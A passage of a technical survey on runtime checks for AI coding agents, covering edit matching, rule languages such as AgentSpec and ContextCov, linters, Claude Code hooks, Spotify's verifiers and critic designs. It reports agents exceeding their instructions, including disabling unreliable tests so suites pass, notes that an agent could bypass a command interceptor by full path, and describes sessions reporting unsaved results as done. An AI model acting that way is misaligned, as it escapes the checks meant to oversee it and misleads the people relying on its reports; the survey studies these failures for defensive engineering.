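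1. Refuse the edit if the quoted text is too short.
2. Look for an exact match, then for one that differs only in spacing. Apply the edit if the match is unique.
3. Otherwise, score the two most similar places, *s*₁ and *s*₂. Apply the edit at the better one only if *s*₁ ≥ 0.90 and *s*₁ − *s*₂ ≥ 0.20.
4. Refuse everything else.

The second condition in step 3 handles repeated code, where two places may both seem to match well. Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the single-place edits after drift, compared with 98% for plain fuzzy matching. The agent has to retry the rest.

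Line numbers can also be made safer if the runtime checks them against the text. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the developer _can1357 (2026) did this by giving every line a short tag computed from its content. The model specifies a line by its number and tag. In the settings file, it would ask to replace line 3 and give the tag for `RETRIES = 3`, but line 3 now contains `TIMEOUT = 30` and has a different tag, so the runtime refuses the edit. A tag of two hexadecimal digits has 256 possible values, so about one wrong line in 256 would pass by chance. Identical lines have identical tags, so the runtime would also miss a shift from one closing brace to another.

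_can1357 compared this format with search-and-replace and with OpenAI's diff-like patch format on 180 small repairs and 16 models. The tags did at least as well as search-and-replace for most models, and the patch format did worst for nearly all of them. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with tags. _can1357 was testing his own tool, but his results include the errors models make when writing edits. Althoubi's table leaves these out because it shows only what happens when a runtime applies flawless edits generated by a program. In _can1357's test, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches failed. The failures were visible, but they used up the agent's time and tokens.

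The same pattern appears in *CODESTRUCT* (2026), which lets an agent edit the structure of a program instead of its raw text. Without that edit tool, GPT-5-mini's costs rose by 38.7%, while its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. According to the paper, plain text replacement can't check the syntax before it applies an edit, so the agent spends extra turns on repairs. A capable agent usually recovers from a bad edit that it notices, so the check mainly saves it the work of repairing the edit.

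### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

The checks so far are the same for every project. A project may also have its own rules, such as "don't send data to unknown websites", and each must specify when it applies and what the runtime should do about a violation. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language in which every rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one of its rules for a coding agent, the trigger is an attempt to run Python code. The condition is that the code contacts an address outside an approved list and also prints or writes out what it receives. The response is to ask the user. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a preset action or have the language model reconsider.

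They tested 25 handwritten rules on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions for coding agents, and report that the rules intercepted over 90% of unsafe executions. In their detailed counts, the agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% after excluding 58 unflagged cases in which the agent had written harmless code instead of the bug the instruction asked for. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 attempts in one category, leaks of information through a program's side effects.

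The researchers also inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless, about one false alarm in six. Since every instruction in the set was risky, the test does not measure false alarms in ordinary programming. In a separate test, a robot agent completed 58.6% of safe tasks without the rules and 54.3% with them.

### From a sentence in AGENTS.md to a check

Many projects already have written rules for coding agents, in files such as AGENTS.md. The runtime puts these rules in the prompt, where the agent may ignore them. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses a language model to turn such files into executable checks.

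Microsoft's code editor VS Code has a file of this kind. Under the heading "Validating TypeScript changes", it forbids the use of `npm run compile` to compile TypeScript files, because the project has a faster build process that runs continuously. ContextCov processes the rule as follows:

1. A parser splits the document into sentences and list items and keeps the headings above each one.
2. A language model uses the headings to rewrite the item as an instruction that makes sense alone: "Block npm run compile commands".
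3. The model classifies it as a rule about commands, with `npm` as the program to watch.
4. The model writes a short Python function that receives a command with its arguments and decides whether to allow it. ContextCov stores the function in a file that developers can read and correct.
5. ContextCov puts a small script, also called `npm`, in a folder that the shell searches first. When the agent types `npm`, the shell finds this script instead of the real program.
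6. The script runs the stored function. If the function objects, the script prints the rule and exits with an error. Otherwise, it starts the real `npm` with the original arguments.

The last two steps don't use a language model, so the same command always gets the same verdict. An agent can easily bypass the interceptor, though, by calling the real `npm` by its full path. A function that looks for `run compile` would also miss `npm run-script compile`, which does the same thing. Sharma designed ContextCov to catch an agent's mistakes, not deliberate attempts to get around the rules.

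Rules about code become queries on the syntax tree, the structure that a parser builds from a source file. For example, one query finds calls to `.then()` in a project that prefers a newer way of handling delayed results. Rules about architecture become checks on file locations or on a graph of imports between files. In VS Code, for example, new files in the `workbench` folder must go into one of four subfolders. When a rule requires judgement, such as a ban on using another component's stored data, a language model assesses the change and can only warn.

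Only the command interceptors act before execution. The other checks read files or pending changes, so they can keep a bad change out of the project's history, but they can't stop it from being written to disk.

### What ContextCov found

In an early evaluation, Sharma applied ContextCov to the instruction files of 723 popular repositories and obtained 46,316 checks, about 64 per repository. Roughly a quarter of the checks were for commands. Of the 34,374 checks that contained program code, all but one were valid Python. This is weak evidence that the checks work, because a function that always returns "no violation" is also valid Python.

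The checks reported more than 500,000 violations, and 81% of the repositories had at least one. Sharma interprets this as a sign that projects drift from their own rules. But the scan covered all existing code, including code written long before the rule was added. No coding agent took part, and the evaluation did not establish how many of the reported violations were real. The total is especially hard to interpret for commands, because a scan of stored files can't show which commands an agent would run.

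A later, more informative evaluation used 300 programming tasks from 12 repositories, most of them in Python. ContextCov produced 788 checks, and 780 of the 781 that contained code were valid. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, examined a sample of 384 reported violations and confirmed 82.8% of them, so about one alarm in six was false, much as with AgentSpec. Sharma compared the model's judgements with human ones on the same sample.

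With ContextCov active, 88.3% of the agent's solutions complied with the rules, compared with 67.0% without it. This is the best evidence so far that enforcing a written rule works better than only stating it, although it comes from the system's developer. For repositories that had no instruction file, Sharma generated one from the project's structure and conventions, and the maintainers might not have wanted those rules.

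### When the translation is wrong

ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. Given the rule "Use pnpm", it blocks the rival tools npm, yarn and bun everywhere in the project. A coding agent that reads the same rule in a prompt can consider the context, and may correctly use npm in a folder that clearly depends on it.

Sharma defends this policy by arguing that developers can correct a false alarm by making the rule more precise, while undetected violations accumulate. That is reasonable when a developer is watching, but an agent working alone for hours has nobody to ask and may look for a way around a block that should not exist. The argument also holds only if a missed violation does more harm than an interruption, which is doubtful for a rule about parentheses.

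Rules can be too narrow or too broad. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules from a tenth of the risky examples, and the rules caught 87.3% of the risky code in the rest. Some rules missed risky code because they protected only the files in the examples and not similar system files. For a robot, o1 turned a rule against pouring liquids where they could do damage into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants.

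Mistakes in the condition that decides when a rule applies are easy to make and hard to see in the results. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote checks for 823 mandatory rules of software projects. Each check has a separate part that finds the code the rule applies to. If this part finds nothing, the result is "inapplicable" and doesn't count as compliance, just as a crashed check should not count as passed. A condition that is too narrow hides violations, so reviewers assess it separately.

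*TellOnce* (2026) uses a compiler to turn a user's corrections into checks, and tests each check before activating it. The compiler generates three to nine test cases, including one that violates the rule, one that complies with it and one to which it doesn't apply. TellOnce rejects a check that gives the wrong verdict on any case. If the rule's meaning is unclear, TellOnce leaves the rule inactive, which is the opposite of Sharma's policy. The tests can catch a badly written check, but the same compiler writes both the check and the expected answers. If the compiler misinterprets a correction, the check may pass every case and still enforce the wrong rule.

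### A permitted edit can still be wrong

Suppose the agent that is repairing `is_leap_year` replaces the old line with

`return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`

The old text occurs once in the file, so the edit is applied in the right place. The new line is valid Python and breaks no project rule. However, the function now gives the right answer for 1900 but the wrong one for 2000, which was a leap year. Checking only the form of the edit can't catch this mistake.

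Althoubi states that the verifier establishes only whether an action is valid and unambiguous, so tests and reviewers are still needed to determine whether it is right. A shell command with real flags can pass this kind of check and still delete the wrong folder. A project can forbid some wrong actions in advance, such as deleting anything outside a temporary folder, but nobody can write a rule for every bug.

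In Sharma's later evaluation, 41% of the solutions that complied with the project's rules (109 of 265) still failed the tests for the task.

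## Checks that run after a file changes

The version of `is_leap_year` that gives the wrong answer for 2000 passes every check on the form of the edit. Once the edit is on disk, the runtime can also run the function. A post-change check has four steps:

1. The runtime detects that a file has changed. A call to the edit tool is an easy signal, but an agent can also change files through the shell, for example with `sed -i`, which rewrites a file in place. To notice those changes, the runtime has to compare the project folder before and after the command.
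2. It reads the file back from disk, because the contents may differ from the text in the model's request. A formatter may have rewritten the file, or another program may have changed it in the meantime.
3. It runs the checks that apply to that kind of file, starting with the cheapest. For `dates.py`, it could parse the file, run a linter and then run `test_dates.py`. If the file doesn't parse, the tests can't add anything, so the runtime can skip them.
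4. If a check fails, the runtime returns the error to the model, undoes the edit, or blocks a later step until the check passes.

The third step can find only the faults that the available tests expose. The faulty function would pass the four tests for 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, so someone would have to add a test for a year such as 2000 to expose the fault.

### SWE-agent's linter

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of a post-change check in *SWE-agent*. Their coding agent, built around GPT-4 Turbo, has a command that replaces a range of lines in a file. The runtime writes the new text to disk and runs flake8, a Python linter, with only eight error codes switched on. These cover syntax errors, bad indentation, undefined names, duplicate parameters and unreadable files, but not style. If flake8 prints nothing, the runtime keeps the edit and shows the model the updated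 part of the file. Otherwise, it restores the old version.

After an edit is undone, the model receives the error, a snippet of the file with the edit applied, and the original snippet. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out each part during development. Without the error, the model could misdiagnose the problem. Without the edited snippet, it sent the same edit again more often. Without the original snippet, it sometimes based its next edit on the rejected text, which was more recent in the prompt.

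They then measured the effect on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug fixes from real Python projects.

| Editing tools | Tasks solved | Share |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Shell commands only | 31 | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the linter | 45 | 15.0% |
| Edit command with the linter | 54 | 18.0% |

The agent solved nine more tasks with the linter than without it, which is weak evidence that the linter helps. Yang and colleagues note that the agent's result on a given task can change considerably from run to run. If the agent had solved 14 tasks only with the linter and 5 only without it, chance could plausibly produce the gap of nine (p ≈ 0.06). The edit command itself has a larger effect in the table, but it also made editing easier in ways unrelated to checking.

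The traces show why a check might help. In 1,185 of 2,294 runs on the full benchmark, at least one edit failed. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure. Part of that drop must come from the difficulty of the edits, since harder edits fail more often. A language model sorted 248 unsuccessful runs by cause and attributed 23.4% to a series of failed edits, even with the linter in place, and 52.0% to solutions that were incorrect or too specific. A linter can't detect most errors in those solutions.

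Models have improved a great deal since then. Lin and colleagues' starting agent, which had only a shell tool, solved three quarters of SWE-bench Verified, a different subset of the same benchmark. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but a current model clearly doesn't need an automatic linter to do well on such tasks. It may make fewer syntax errors, or repair them when the code fails to run. The three-point gain with GPT-4 Turbo is therefore a poor estimate of the gain for a current agent, which may benefit more in cost than in accuracy.

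### Unfinished refactoring

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the linter also caused a problem. In one run, the model submitted an edit removing the parameter `orientation_strategy` from a function in pvlib, a library for modelling solar power. The body of the function still used the parameter, so flake8 reported an undefined name and the runtime undid the edit. To remove the parameter, the model had to delete every use first. It couldn't make all the changes in one edit because the file viewer showed too little of the function at once.

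The same difficulty arises when an agent renames `is_leap_year` and three other files call it. The rename takes four edits, and a type checker that reads the whole project reports errors after each of the first three. If the runtime undoes any edit that leaves an error, the agent never gets past the first edit.

The agent can get around this by adding the new name while keeping the old one, updating the three callers, and then deleting the old name. That takes five edits, and the project passes the check after each one. However, the model has to work out that it needs this order, and it may not be able to do so from a bare error message.

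SWE-agent runs flake8 on one file at a time, so it would accept the first edit in the rename, provided `dates.py` contained no other use of the old name. A check limited to one file allows an unfinished change across several files, but it also misses callers that the agent forgot to update.

The three possible responses to a failed check treat unfinished work differently.

| Response | File on disk | Effect on a refactoring | Main risk |
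| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Return the error | New version | The agent can continue | The model ignores a real error |
| Undo the edit | Old version | The agent must find an order in which every step passes | The agent loses the correct parts of the edit |
| Block a later step | New version | The agent can continue up to the blocked step | A false alarm stops the agent |

Undoing an edit makes most sense when the new file doesn't parse, since even a refactoring rarely requires a file to be unparsable partway through. For an undefined name or a type error, returning the error to the agent is usually better, because the next edit may fix it. A block suits steps that affect other people, such as committing the change to the shared project. It shouldn't cover the edit tool, which the agent needs to fix the error and lift the block.

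Errors that were in the file before the agent edited it can also cause false alarms. SWE-agent's design relies on the original code being free of the errors it checks for. If a file already contains an undefined name, the runtime undoes every edit that doesn't also remove it. A runtime for ordinary projects can run the check before and after each edit and count only the new errors.

### After each edit or after a batch

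Checking after a group of edits avoids most alarms about unfinished work. If the model requests all four edits of the rename in one response, the runtime can apply them together and run the type checker once. It finds no errors, whereas checking after each edit would have raised three alarms.

Batches also save time. A 30-second test run after each of 40 edits takes 20 minutes in total, but running it after every tenth edit takes only two. However, a failure could then come from any of the last ten edits. The runtime can search for the cause by repeatedly restoring the halfway state and testing it, which takes about four extra runs. This only works if the code was supposed to pass at the intermediate points, and during a refactoring it often wasn't.

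A reasonable compromise is to parse the file after every edit and leave type checks and tests until the end of a batch of edits. This should save time and compute, but Yang and colleagues did not test it, since they tested only a check that runs after every edit.

### Hooks after an edit in Claude Code

SWE-agent has its linter built in. In Claude Code, the user supplies the check as a hook and chooses when it runs. Four events in Anthropic's reference are relevant to file changes:

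- `PostToolUse` fires after a tool call succeeds. A filter such as `Edit|Write` restricts it to the tools that change files, and a further condition can restrict it to one file type.
- `PostToolUseFailure` fires after a tool call fails.
- `PostToolBatch` fires once after a group of parallel tool calls, before the next request to the model.
- `FileChanged` fires when a watched file changes on disk.

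The script receives a JSON record that includes the session, the current folder, the name of the tool and the tool's input. For an edit, the input contains the file's path, so the script can open the file. The record also includes the path of the session's transcript, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code writes the transcript with a delay, so it may lack the most recent messages.

Unlike a hook that fires when the agent tries to stop, a `PostToolUse` hook can only report. Whether the report reaches the model depends on the script's exit code and on which of its two output channels it uses, standard output or standard error. If the script prints plain text, the rules are:

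| Exit code | What happens to the result |
| :- | :- |
| 0 | Standard output goes to a debug log, and the model receives nothing |
| 2 | The model receives the text from standard error |
| Any other code | The user gets a notice with the first line from standard error |

It is easy to get this wrong. When flake8 finds a problem, it prints the details to standard output and exits with code 1. A hook that simply calls flake8 therefore finds the error without passing it to the model. The following script sends the details to the right channel and changes the exit code:

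```bash
#!/bin/bash
file=$(jq -r '.tool_input.file_path')
flake8 --select=E999,F821 "$file" >&2 || exit 2
```

The second line extracts the path from the JSON record, and the third checks the file for syntax errors and undefined names. But if flake8 isn't installed, the script also exits with 2, and the model receives "command not found" as if its edit had caused the problem. A more careful script would treat the file as "not checked" when the linter cannot start.

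Anthropic's reference describes other behaviors that can make a hook check the wrong version of the code. All hooks that match an event run in parallel. If one hook reformats a file and another lints it, the linter may read the old version, so both commands belong in one script. When the agent works in a separate copy of the repository (a worktree), the variable for the project folder still points to the original, so a hook that runs its tests there would test code the agent hasn't touched. The record's current-folder field, however, points to the folder where the agent is working.

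The tool-name filter `Edit|Write` also doesn't match shell commands, so a change made with `sed -i` triggers no check. `FileChanged` detects changes on disk, but the user has to list the file names in advance, which works better for a few settings files than for a whole project. A hook on shell commands can compare the folder with its earlier state, but it also has to run on `PostToolUseFailure`, because a command may rewrite three files and then fail on the fourth.

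For slow checks, `PostToolBatch` comes closest to the batch schedule described above. It helps only if the model requests several edits in one response, since otherwise each batch contains one edit. A hook can also run in the background and wake the model if it exits with code 2. The agent doesn't have to wait, but it may have changed the code again by the time the result arrives. By default, Claude Code cancels a foreground hook after ten minutes and discards its output.

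### A small published implementation

forge_agent's *verify.rs* shows how little code a post-change check needs. It belongs to forgekit-agent, a library for coding agents in the programming language Rust, and its heading is "post-mutation validation", where "mutation" means an ordinary file change. The code runs three checks in order:

1. It runs `cargo check`, which compiles the project without producing a finished program, and collects every output line that contains "error:" or "warning:".
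2. It runs `cargo test` and looks for a line that contains both "test result:" and "FAILED".
3. It calls a function that should look for broken references between parts of the program. This function is a placeholder and adds the note "skipped (not yet implemented)".

The result is "passed" if the list of messages contains no errors. The code returns the result and the list without changing any files, so the calling program has to decide whether to undo the edit, block a later step or just inform the model.

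The second check can pass even when the tests don't compile, which is a serious flaw. Suppose the agent adds a required parameter to a function and updates the main program but not the tests. `cargo check` reports no error because it doesn't compile test code by default. `cargo test` then fails to compile the tests, so none of them run. Because there is no "test result:" line, the check records no error and returns "passed". Checking the exit status of `cargo test` would have caught the failure.

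This mistakenly counts "not checked" as "passed" for a common kind of edit. The library's own two tests couldn't have found the mistake because neither runs a check on any code. One creates the checker and then asserts that true is true, and the other compares the labels for errors and warnings. forge_agent also provides no measurement of whether the check improves an agent's work, so it is useful only as an example of the design.

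### Why the check has to read the disk

A check can also go wrong if it relies on the conversation for a file's state. Terminal output shows what a program printed, which may differ from what it saved. In a long session, even that output may survive only as a summary, because Claude Code condenses older parts of the conversation when the prompt becomes too long, a process called compaction.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a Claude Code session with Opus 4.7 on 11 July 2026. Claude Code was running a Python script that sent a series of requests to an online service and was supposed to save the results in a JSON file. The first two requests succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal, but a time limit ended the script before it could save them. The exit code was 143, which means the process had received a termination signal.

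The summary recorded the first two requests as completed and included values from their results. A new Opus 4.6 session treated this as fact, as did a separate Claude chat when the user mentioned the results there. When someone finally opened the file, it listed 11 failed requests and no successful results. The failures were presumably from another run, since the script was terminated before it wrote its output.

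The summary accurately described what had appeared on the screen. The error was to treat those results as saved, and the summary did not mention that the command had failed. A post-change check that opened the file would have found the discrepancy in a fraction of a second.

The evidence for this failure is a single case. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* adds three others from the same person's work over two days and calls all four "structurally identical", but none of the other three involves a terminated command:

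- A database synchronisation had failed silently for 20 days, and the model reported that the system was working.
- The model treated a lookup function as if it had been applied to the data, although nobody had run it.
- The model presented a list of files as current when it was weeks out of date.

The paper also calls the failure reproducible, although its author observed the terminated-command case only once. There is no basis for estimating how often compaction produces such errors, and other users may rarely encounter them. The case does show that a false result can pass from one session to another without anyone checking the file.

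The paper recommends that the runtime keep each command's exit code with its output. If the code indicates a failure, the runtime should check the saved file or mark the output as unconfirmed. A Claude Code hook could do part of this. The `SessionStart` event fires again after compaction, and Claude Code adds whatever the hook's script prints to the model's prompt. The script could count the successful entries in the JSON file and print the number, giving the model a current figure beside the old summary. The model could still rely on the summary, and the paper doesn't test a remedy of this kind.

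### Requiring the agent to read files back

A runtime can also make reading back a rule for the agent. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, include this among 41 rules for agents that work with files, databases and other tools. They write it as

∀*c*: write_file. ∃*c′*: read_file. *c* ≺ *c′* ∧ path(*c*) = path(*c′*)

After every call that writes a file, a later call must read the same path. A second rule requires the same after an edit.

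A gate on individual calls can't enforce this rule, because the required read can come after the write. Soteria therefore checks the rule before the agent starts and again when the task ends. For the first check, a language model writes a plan in a small formal language, and a program verifier called Dafny tests whether every path through the plan obeys the rules. If Dafny finds a violation, the model has to revise the plan. For the second, the runtime searches the record of calls for missing reads. During the task, a monitor blocks calls that break other rules, such as a write before the agent has listed the folder.

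He et al. tested Soteria on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that require several tools. They compared it with an unguarded agent, which had the rules only in its prompt, and with three systems that check tool calls at runtime, including AgentSpec. None of the three prevented every violation. In one unguarded run, Gemini 3 Flash retrieved a list of machine-learning experiments, wrote the best one to a file and stopped. It made only two tool calls but broke three rules, including the one about reading the file back.

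The table gives the number of tasks out of 43, with the figure for the unguarded agent first and the figure for Soteria second.

| Model | Broke at least one rule | Completed the task | Completed it without breaking a rule |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 25 → 0 | 5 → 5 | 1 → 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21 → 0 | 6 → 7 | 1 → 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 → 0 | 7 → 4 | 2 → 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 → 0 | 13 → 8 | 5 → 8 |

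He and colleagues count a task as a success if the agent completes it without breaking a rule, and by that measure all four models improved. For a user who mainly wants the job done, the middle column matters more. The total in that column fell from 31 completed tasks to 24, and Opus fell from 13 to 8. These numbers are too small to show that enforcement reduces task completion. Even if Opus had lost five tasks under Soteria and gained none, the difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.06). But the results don't support the paper's general claim that agents can have safety without losing usefulness. That support comes from two customer-service benchmarks, where every model completed more tasks under Soteria, but those tasks involve flight reservations and shop orders, not files.

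The zeros in the first column are weaker evidence than they seem, because the evaluation uses the same rules that Soteria enforces. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The count covers all 41 rules, so it doesn't show how many tasks broke the read-back rule, although they report that writing without checking was the most common kind of violation.

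Over the 43 tasks, Gemini made 281 writes and 685 reads without enforcement, and 62 writes and 658 reads with Soteria. Most of the change came from writing less rather than reading more, and writing less also gave the agent fewer opportunities to break the rule.

The rule requires only a read at some point after the write, possibly long after, and one read at the end can cover several writes to the same file. It doesn't require comparing the contents with the task's requirements, so an agent could read back a file full of failed requests, carry on and still comply. The runtime can do the reading more reliably, as SWE-agent does when it displays the updated file after each edit.

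The read-back rule also applies only when the agent calls the tool for writing or editing files. It would not have applied in the compaction case, because the agent had used the shell to start a Python script that was meant to save the results.

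## Checks that decide whether the agent may stop

A check at the end of a turn can cover the whole project, whichever tool changed the files. The check can be a deterministic gate, an ordinary program such as a compiler or test suite. It can also be a model judge, a language model that reads the finished work and decides whether to accept it.

### Spotify's checks before a pull request

Spotify uses coding agents for maintenance across thousands of software components. The agents run unsupervised, and engineers first see their work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the shared code. *Background Coding Agents*, a Spotify post from December 2025, describes three kinds of failure. An agent that produces no pull request is a minor annoyance. If the pull request fails the automatic tests, an engineer has to decide whether half-broken code is worth repairing.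 The most serious failure is a pull request that passes the tests but does the wrong thing, because reviewers can easily miss it among thousands of changes.

The runtime chooses its checks, called verifiers, from the contents of the repository. If the top folder contains `pom.xml`, the settings file of the Java build tool Maven, the runtime turns on the Maven verifier. The verifiers cover formatting, building and testing. The agent runs them all through a single tool and isn't shown which programs the tool starts. If a check fails, the tool uses text patterns to pick out the most relevant error lines and returns only those. On success, it returns a very short message. This keeps build output from filling the prompt, although a badly chosen pattern could leave out the line that explains the error.

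The agent can call the tool at any time, but the runtime itself runs all the relevant verifiers before a pull request opens, using a hook that fires when Claude Code tries to stop. If any verifier fails, the pull request doesn't open and the user gets an error message.

After the verifiers finish, a model judge compares the change with the original prompt. Spotify added the judge because some agents made unrequested changes, such as refactoring code or disabling unreliable tests. A test suite can't detect an unrequested refactoring that works, and disabling a failing test makes the suite pass.

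Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent recovered in half of those. The most common reason for a veto was that the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many of the vetoes were right. If 20% of the changes were out of scope and the judge caught them all, it also vetoed 5 of every 80 acceptable changes, or about 6%. If only 10% were out of scope and it caught them all, it also vetoed 15 of every 90 acceptable changes, or about 17%. The published figures fit both cases. The post also includes no failure rates for the deterministic verifiers and no comparison with sessions that had no judge.

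The verifiers run only on Linux machines with x86 processors, but Spotify's iOS apps need macOS. Spotify also attributes some failures to components with few or no tests, where a passing test run is weak evidence that a change works.

### The Claude Code team's account

*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) is Anthropic's account of how its developers use its own product. According to the post, Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code, and automatic verification lets a developer supervise dozens or hundreds of agents instead of one or two.

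The post reports only one measured effect, from internal tests on generating structured files. A separate grader that checked the work against a rubric raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The 10-point gain is the best case, and the post gives no average, sample size or cost.

Osmani recommends three kinds of test for agents. End-to-end tests run the whole application as a user would, for example from filling a shopping cart to reaching the confirmation page. Property tests use thousands of generated inputs to check a statement that should always hold, such as that decoding an encoded text returns the original. Differential tests run the old and new programs on the same inputs and report every difference.

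A differential test would work well for `is_leap_year` if someone lists the intended differences, as Osmani advises. Between 1800 and 2100, a correct fix changes the answer for 1800, 1900 and 2100, so it passes if those three years are on the approved list. The faulty fix from earlier also changes the answer for 2000, which the test reports.

The post also warns that if a test fails at random, the agent gets into the habit of rerunning it instead of fixing the code.

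### Seventeen designs compared

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* is a much broader controlled comparison, covering 17 designs and seven coding models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers used 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, and planned three attempts per task for each model and design. Without added verification, the agents succeeded in 55.1% of attempts on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench.

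Two of the designs add an instruction to the opening prompt, three send reminders while the agent works, and eight act when the agent tries to finish. The researchers call these eight completion gates, but unlike Spotify's verifiers, they don't run any tests. When the agent takes a turn without a tool call, the runtime sends a fixed message. Depending on the design, the agent is asked to reread its changes, to run them, or to keep working because an automated verification has supposedly found the task incomplete. No such verification has taken place, and the runtime rejects correct and faulty work alike. After one message, it accepts the agent's next attempt to stop.

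The other four designs use an independent critic, a cheaper model (Qwen3.7-Plus) that starts without the agent's conversation. It receives the task and the changes, and two of the designs also give it the record of the agent's work. The critic can run its own tests in the agent's sandbox but may not alter the work. It is instructed to accept the work only if a test it ran shows that the work meets the requirements, so an inconclusive check counts as a failure. If the critic objects, the agent receives the objection and revises once. The runtime then accepts the revision without another review.

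The table gives the average change in accuracy over the seven models, in percentage points, and the cost relative to the plain agent.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Instruction in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08× | 0.94× |
| Instruction in the user's request | +1.2 | −1.1 | 1.03× | 0.93× |
| Reminders during the work (3 designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
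| At the end: reread the changes | +0.7 | +0.5 | – | – |
| At the end: run the changes (3 designs) | +2.6 to +4.5 | −0.5 to +1.5 | – | – |
| The same request, also sent at 80% of the time limit | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13× | 1.20× |
| At the end: work rejected (3 designs) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× | 1.48–1.56× |
| Independent critic (4 designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

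The researchers advise against asking the main agent to recheck its own work at the end, and recommend a cheap critic instead. On SWE-bench, the best rejection message gained 6.2 points and the best critic gained 6.6, so the argument for the critic there depends on its price. The critic's input tokens cost a sixth as much as Qwen3.7-Max's but twice as much as DeepSeek V4-Flash's, so its relative price depends on which model the main agent uses.

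The tables of results have no error bars. Each average comes from roughly 600 attempts, and if these were independent, chance could move the difference between two designs by about 5.5 points either way. The true margin is probably smaller because every design was tested on the same tasks. The critic's larger gains on Terminal-Bench are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the differences between neighbouring rows could be. The researchers also chose the tasks partly by how the plain agent had done on them, which exaggerates the gains of every other design if the same runs also serve as the baseline.

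A third benchmark consists of 18 visual tasks, such as a playable game or an interactive 3D scene. Human raters compared each result with the plain agent's without knowing which was which. The critic's net preference, the share of wins minus the share of losses, was between +13.2 and +23.8 points, compared with +2.7 for the one completion message tested. Much of the critic's advantage came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, for which its net preference was between +71 and +92 points. The average for the other six models was only about +4 to +13 points.

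### Repairs and damage after an objection

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* gives no overall count of how often an objection led to a repair or damaged correct work. The accuracy figures show only the balance:

change in accuracy = share of attempts repaired − share of attempts damaged

A gain of 6 points could mean 6% repaired and none damaged, or 16% repaired and 10% damaged. The difference matters to users who care about predictable results.

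The agents' behavior after a completion message on Terminal-Bench provides some indirect evidence. After a rejection, they changed files in 86% to 96% of runs, depending on the model, and typically took 12 to 19 more steps. After a request to reread the changes, they edited files in 38% to 66% of runs and took 4 to 6 more steps. The plain agents solved more than half of the attempts, so many edits after a rejection must have been to work that was already correct.

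Accuracy also fell more often with the completion messages than with the critics. Each design has 14 comparisons, one for each of seven models on two benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 27 of 112 comparisons with the eight completion messages and in 5 of 56 with the four critics. Some of these drops are due to chance, but Kimi did worse on Terminal-Bench with six of the eight messages.

The researchers describe ten cases, chosen as illustrations. In one task, the agent had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contain an IP address. MiniMax's pattern missed any date that came before the address. A critic tested such a line and reported the failure, and the agent corrected the pattern. In another run of the same task, a rejection with no explanation was enough, because the agent wrote more tests and found the fault itself. In a third case, Qwen3.7-Max had translated an old COBOL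 program into Python, and its own comparisons had all passed. When the critic tried a payment larger than the balance, the Python version wrote a minus sign that the original format has no room for, and the agent fixed it.

A recheck can itself make a task fail. Kimi had set up a server that publishes two branches of a project. When the runtime prompted it to recheck its work, Kimi tested the server by publishing sample content and did not remove it, so the task failed. A gate that runs its own tests on a scratch copy would avoid this.

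A check at the end also depends on the agent getting that far. In the three designs with published figures, between 50% and 93% of runs on Terminal-Bench reached the completion message. Some designs therefore also send the message once 80% of the allowed time has passed. In one of the ten cases, the critic correctly diagnosed a fault, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent finished the repair.

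### An audit request that the runtime sends

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer message of this sort. After the agent submits a patch, a hook tells it to assume the patch is wrong and look for proof. The agent should work out the correct result from the bug report alone, write throwaway tests, go through a list of edge cases and check that nothing else has broken. The runtime sends the message up to three times.

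This approach combines a prompt with runtime control. The runtime controls when the audit happens, so the model can't avoid the request. But the model still decides which tests to run, how to interpret them and whether to change the patch. The audit produces no verdict outside the conversation, so the runtime has nothing to enforce.

The experiment used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

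| Procedure | Tasks solved | Agent steps per solved task |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One attempt | 189 (37.8%) | 219 |
| One attempt with up to three audits | 184 (36.8%) | 1,029 |
| Eight attempts | 234 (46.8%) | 1,179 |
| Search guided by tests on the old and new code | 264 (52.8%) | 503 |
| The same search without tests on the old code | 237 (47.4%) | 665 |

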